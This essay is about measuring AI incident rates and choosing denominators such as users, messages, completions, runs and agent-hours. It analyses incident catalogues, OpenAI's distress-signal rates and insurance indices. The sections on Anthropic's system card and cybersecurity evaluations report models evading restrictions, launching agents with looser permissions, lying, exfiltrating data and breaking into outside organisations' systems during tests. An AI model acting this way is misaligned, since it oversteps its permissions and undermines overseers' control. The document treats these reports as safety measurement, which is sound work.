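Somebody suffered a real consequence in 184 of the catalogue's 487 records, or 38%. Only five of those 184 are among the 285 records of security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. The other 179 are among the 202 records of attacks and accidents in actual use. If researchers had published twice as many of these disclosures and demonstrations, the 38% would have dropped to about 24% with no change in what agents do.

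The same effect can make one kind of agent look more dangerous than another. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 8% of the records for simple assistants involve real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records come from researchers. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the figures were 42% and 45%. This adjustment is rough because some of the subgroups it uses contain only one or two records, but it removes most of the apparent effect of autonomy.

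The failures in the numerator are also hard to count, because one record can represent many harms. Kumar and colleagues enter a malware campaign as one record however many victims it has. Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated the number of harms behind each entry in another collection, the AI Incident Database. For conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found two entries for 2024, representing an estimated two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in harms came from two entries that described whole populations of users or chatbots instead of single cases.

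### Stand-ins for exposure

When nobody publishes the amount of use, researchers look for something that might rise and fall with it. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow methods for tracking diseases from incomplete reports. For automated cars, they have a direct measure of use and divide incidents by the autonomous miles that companies report to California. For fraud with deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people), they use the total stars of eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing website where programmers star projects they like. They halve the weight of each star every 24 months, so 10,000 stars from two years ago count as 5,000.

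GitHub stars are a poor measure of the opportunity for fraud. Someone can star a program and never run it, and a criminal group can make thousands of fakes without starring anything. Commercial deepfake services may not appear on GitHub at all. Abraham and colleagues concluded that their statistical model was inadequate by itself, even for cars. They recommended that panels of experts use it to judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control.

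Mengesha and colleagues grade such estimates in four tiers. An analyst should use direct measurement if an authoritative source exists, and otherwise combine several partial sources. If neither is possible, experts can suggest a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should give no estimate. Deliberate attacks often fall into the last tier because attackers don't report their attempts. In the framework's test cases, the trends for both cyberattacks and deepfake scams were impossible to classify.

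### Is use growing faster than incidents?

Insurers need exposure figures to set premiums. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to construct an equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile. They found that between 2023 and 2025 incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years.

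Both figures are indices, which means that they measure growth and not amounts. The incident index combines four series:

- reports in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's content-moderation notices and actions, and its reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material
- the accounts banned by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and its reports to the same clearing house
- lawsuits about generative AI.

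The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed by models, and business spending on model access. Trout and colleagues divide each series by its 2023 value and average the results, counting spending twice to balance the consumer series. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, a ratio of 19.6%.

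An average of growth multiples gives most weight to the fastest-growing series, and business spending grew 25-fold. The size of the decline depends heavily on which series an analyst compares.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Incidents per unit of use at the end (start = 100%) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 8.7% | 71% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 12.1% | 65% |
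| Incident index | Usage index | 2023–2025 | 19.6% | 56% |
| OpenAI's moderation | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The last row is the only one in which the incidents and the use come from the same company, and it shows the smallest decline. OpenAI's moderation figure grew 5.1-fold in a year while messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by an eighth. Mengesha and colleagues collected figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average for 2025 was about 2.6 times the average for 2024, and moderation per user nearly doubled. The two rates moved in opposite directions because the average user sent more messages.

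None of the usage series is clearly right for agents. In user counts, someone who sends one question a week counts the same as someone who keeps ten agents running all day. Token counts rise when models reason at greater length about the same task, and Google's token counts include the AI text in its search results. Spending tracks agents' work more closely, but it understates growth in use when prices fall and leaves out models that companies run themselves.

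Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with every possible choice of one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions, so no single series produces the result. This check doesn't rule out a bias across the incident data, and Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine. If the share reported fell from 10% to 2% in two years, incidents per unit of use would appear to fall by 80% even if safety hadn't improved. Moderation figures have the opposite problem, since a company that searches harder finds more violations.

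It is reasonable to conclude that use grew faster than *recorded* incidents. Trout and colleagues claim little more, and call the exercise descriptive. Their ratio doesn't measure severity, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. The ratio fell even though the incident index roughly doubled every year.

### Per user and per message at OpenAI

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can count use directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an early example, gives rates in two units.

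| Possible sign of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is higher because a user counts if any message that week shows the sign, while most of that user's other messages may be ordinary. If both columns count the same thing,

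share of messages = share of users × (messages with the sign per affected user ÷ messages per average user).

For psychosis or mania, the ratio in brackets is 0.01 ÷ 0.07, or one-seventh. If the average user sent 50 messages a week, an affected user would send about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI doesn't give the average, so nobody outside the company can complete the conversion. Rounding adds uncertainty, because "0.01%" could mean anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

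Messages with the sign are concentrated among relatively few people, so it would also be wrong to convert the per-message rate to a per-user rate by treating messages as independent. At 0.01% per message, 50 independent messages per user would give 0.5% of users at least one message with the sign, seven times the published share.

The two suicide figures measure different things. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Knowing the average number of messages per user therefore wouldn't be enough to convert one figure into the other.

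More importantly, these figures measure how often users show signs of distress, which is a rate of triggering events rather than of failures. A failure rate would also require the share of those messages that ChatGPT handles badly. OpenAI says that an update reduced inadequate responses to suicidal users by about 65%, but does not give the starting level. It also reports that the new model responded as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use.

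Detection errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, the measured rate is about twice the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases.

Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% figure to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to Americans at risk of suicide. They multiplied it by estimated weekly users of all chatbots, counted roughly one conversation per affected user per week, and got 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated from OpenAI's tests that 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that. By this estimate, bad conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, even though their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

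The estimated decline comes almost entirely from the assumed shares of inadequate responses, which are based on the tests that OpenAI calls unrepresentative. The 0.15% doesn't affect the decline, because it multiplies both the bad conversations and all the conversations and cancels out when one is divided by the other. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. That figure is hard to interpret because their simulation varies harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated one from the other.

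### Misbehaviour per completion and per training episode

Rates for agents at work began to appear in 2026. That April, Anthropic published a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. It gives rates from automated monitoring of the model, including earlier versions, in use inside the company. These rates are per completion, which usually means one output from the model. The card also gives rates per episode from training.

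| Behaviour | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | Below 0.01% | Completion |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably wanted | Below 0.01% | Completion |
| Clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% | Completion |
| Transferring data without authorisation | Below 0.0002% | Completion |
| Gaining more access than intended when blocked | About 0.2% | Training episode |
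| Trying to bypass limits on internet access | About 0.05% | Training episode |
| Succeeding in bypassing them | About 0.01% | Training episode |

The rates in the first and fifth rows can't be compared directly, because an episode can contain many completions. If each episode had 20 completions and each affected episode had one violation, a rate of 0.2% per episode would equal 0.01% per completion. The two rates therefore don't establish that the model misbehaved at least 20 times as often in training. The behaviours in the two rows are also defined differently.

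An employer would want to know the rate per work session. If a session has 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion means an average of one attempt to get around restrictions per 100 sessions. If attempts come ten at a time because a blocked agent keeps trying, an average of only one session in 1,000 includes any. Anthropic doesn't report how many completions a session has or how attempts cluster. It does say attempts are most common when the model lacks access it needs or a fault blocks its work, so a company with stricter permissions or less reliable software might see a higher rate.

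The last two rows share a denominator, so they can be compared without further data. About one in five training episodes with an attempt to bypass the internet limits included a successful one.

### One set of break-ins, several denominators

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for tests of hacking ability in which a model had reached the real internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three outside organisations across six of the 141,006 test runs where internet access might have been possible. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation. The rate is therefore about one in 47,000 runs if an analyst counts the three incidents, or one in 23,500 if they count the six runs.

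In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

| Denominator | Size | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in the first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
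| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts searched | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, even though it includes one more incident. It measures how rare such break-ins were across a large and varied collection of work, so it would be a badly misleading estimate of the chance that a hacking test with an open internet connection goes wrong. The first rate is closer to that chance but not exact, because the fourth incident came from a group of tests that the first search had missed, and Anthropic doesn't say how large that group was.

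None of these figures can be converted to a rate per hour. Anthropic reports about 10 to 34 hours of active work for each run with a break-in, but doesn't report how long the other runs lasted. If the 141,006 runs averaged one hour, the six break-ins give a rate of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they averaged ten hours, the rate is a tenth of that. Long runs may well be overrepresented among the failures, so the length of those runs is a poor guide to the length of the average run.

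Most reports leave open whether one agent or several were involved, but the September account states that each break-in involved a single copy of a model working alone. The seven runs were therefore not one group of agents acting together. They were not independent either, because all the tests came from the same outside company and misconfigurations had left the internet connection open.

OpenAI has reported on its own staff's coding agents in another unit, the trajectory, which is a record of what an agent did on a job. According to IT Brief UK, its monitoring system checked tens of millions of trajectories over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest level of alarm. If there were at least 20 million independent trajectories and the monitor missed nothing, the true rate was below about one in 7 million trajectories with 95% confidence. Converting that to a rate per hour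 or per action would require the average length of a trajectory.

### One standard unit or several

A standard unit would make companies' figures comparable and stop companies from choosing whichever unit makes their figures look best. For example, OpenAI's rate for signs of psychosis is one-seventh as high per message as per user. In US transport, the same complaint about incompatible denominators led the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to propose common ones.

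Units of exposure for AI agents are difficult to use because their meaning changes quickly. An agent-hour might change more in one year than a flight hour has in 50. If new hardware makes an agent twice as fast and it does the same work with the same number of failures, its failure rate per hour doubles. Rates per token shift when a new model is wordier, and rates per task shift as agents improve and take on larger tasks.

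Different users of the figures also need different units. A hospital that gives an agent access to patient records might want failures per irreversible action, an insurer might want failures per customer per year, and a government might want the expected total number of failures. Publishing several rates serves all of them, but only if readers can convert one rate into another. Anthropic's system card uses two units and gives no way to convert between them.

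A better solution is for developers to report a standard set of facts with each failure rate and let readers choose the unit. Four facts are enough for most purposes: total exposure, run length, actions per run and the number of copies running in parallel. Suppose a developer reports 12 failures in 90 days, along with the following facts.

| Published fact | What it allows a reader to calculate |
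|---|---|
| 3 million runs in total | One failure in 250,000 runs |
| 30 minutes per run on average | 1.5 million agent-hours and 8 failures per million hours |
| 40 actions per run on average | 120 million actions and one failure in 10 million |
| At most 5,000 copies at once; no two failures on the same day | No sign that one cause made many copies fail together |

The average number of copies follows from the other facts, since 1.5 million agent-hours divided by the 2,160 hours in the 90 days is about 694. The developer has to supply the peak and the timing of the failures.

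Averages alone are not enough to forecast failures in longer runs. The developer could divide the runs into bands, such as under an hour, one to ten hours and over ten hours, and report the number of runs, total hours and failures in each. Readers could then see whether long runs fail more often per hour. The developer would also have to define a failure and estimate how many failures the monitor misses.

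Developers that host their own models can produce most of these numbers from their logs, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests. Those that consider the amount of use a trade secret may prefer to round each total to one significant figure. This would hide most of the commercial detail and change the resulting rate by no more than about half, far less than the factor of 2,900 above.

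Outsiders would still have to trust the totals. Lin and colleagues point out that the company with the best exposure data, such as Waymo with its mileage, also has an interest in the result. They therefore ask for open methods and independent replication where possible. Insurers could provide another check. Trout and colleagues want premiums to reflect how much a customer uses AI, and suggest that insurers get this information from model developers, much as some car insurers track driving. Neither approach would cover open-weight models running on their users' own computers, because no company has a record of all that use.
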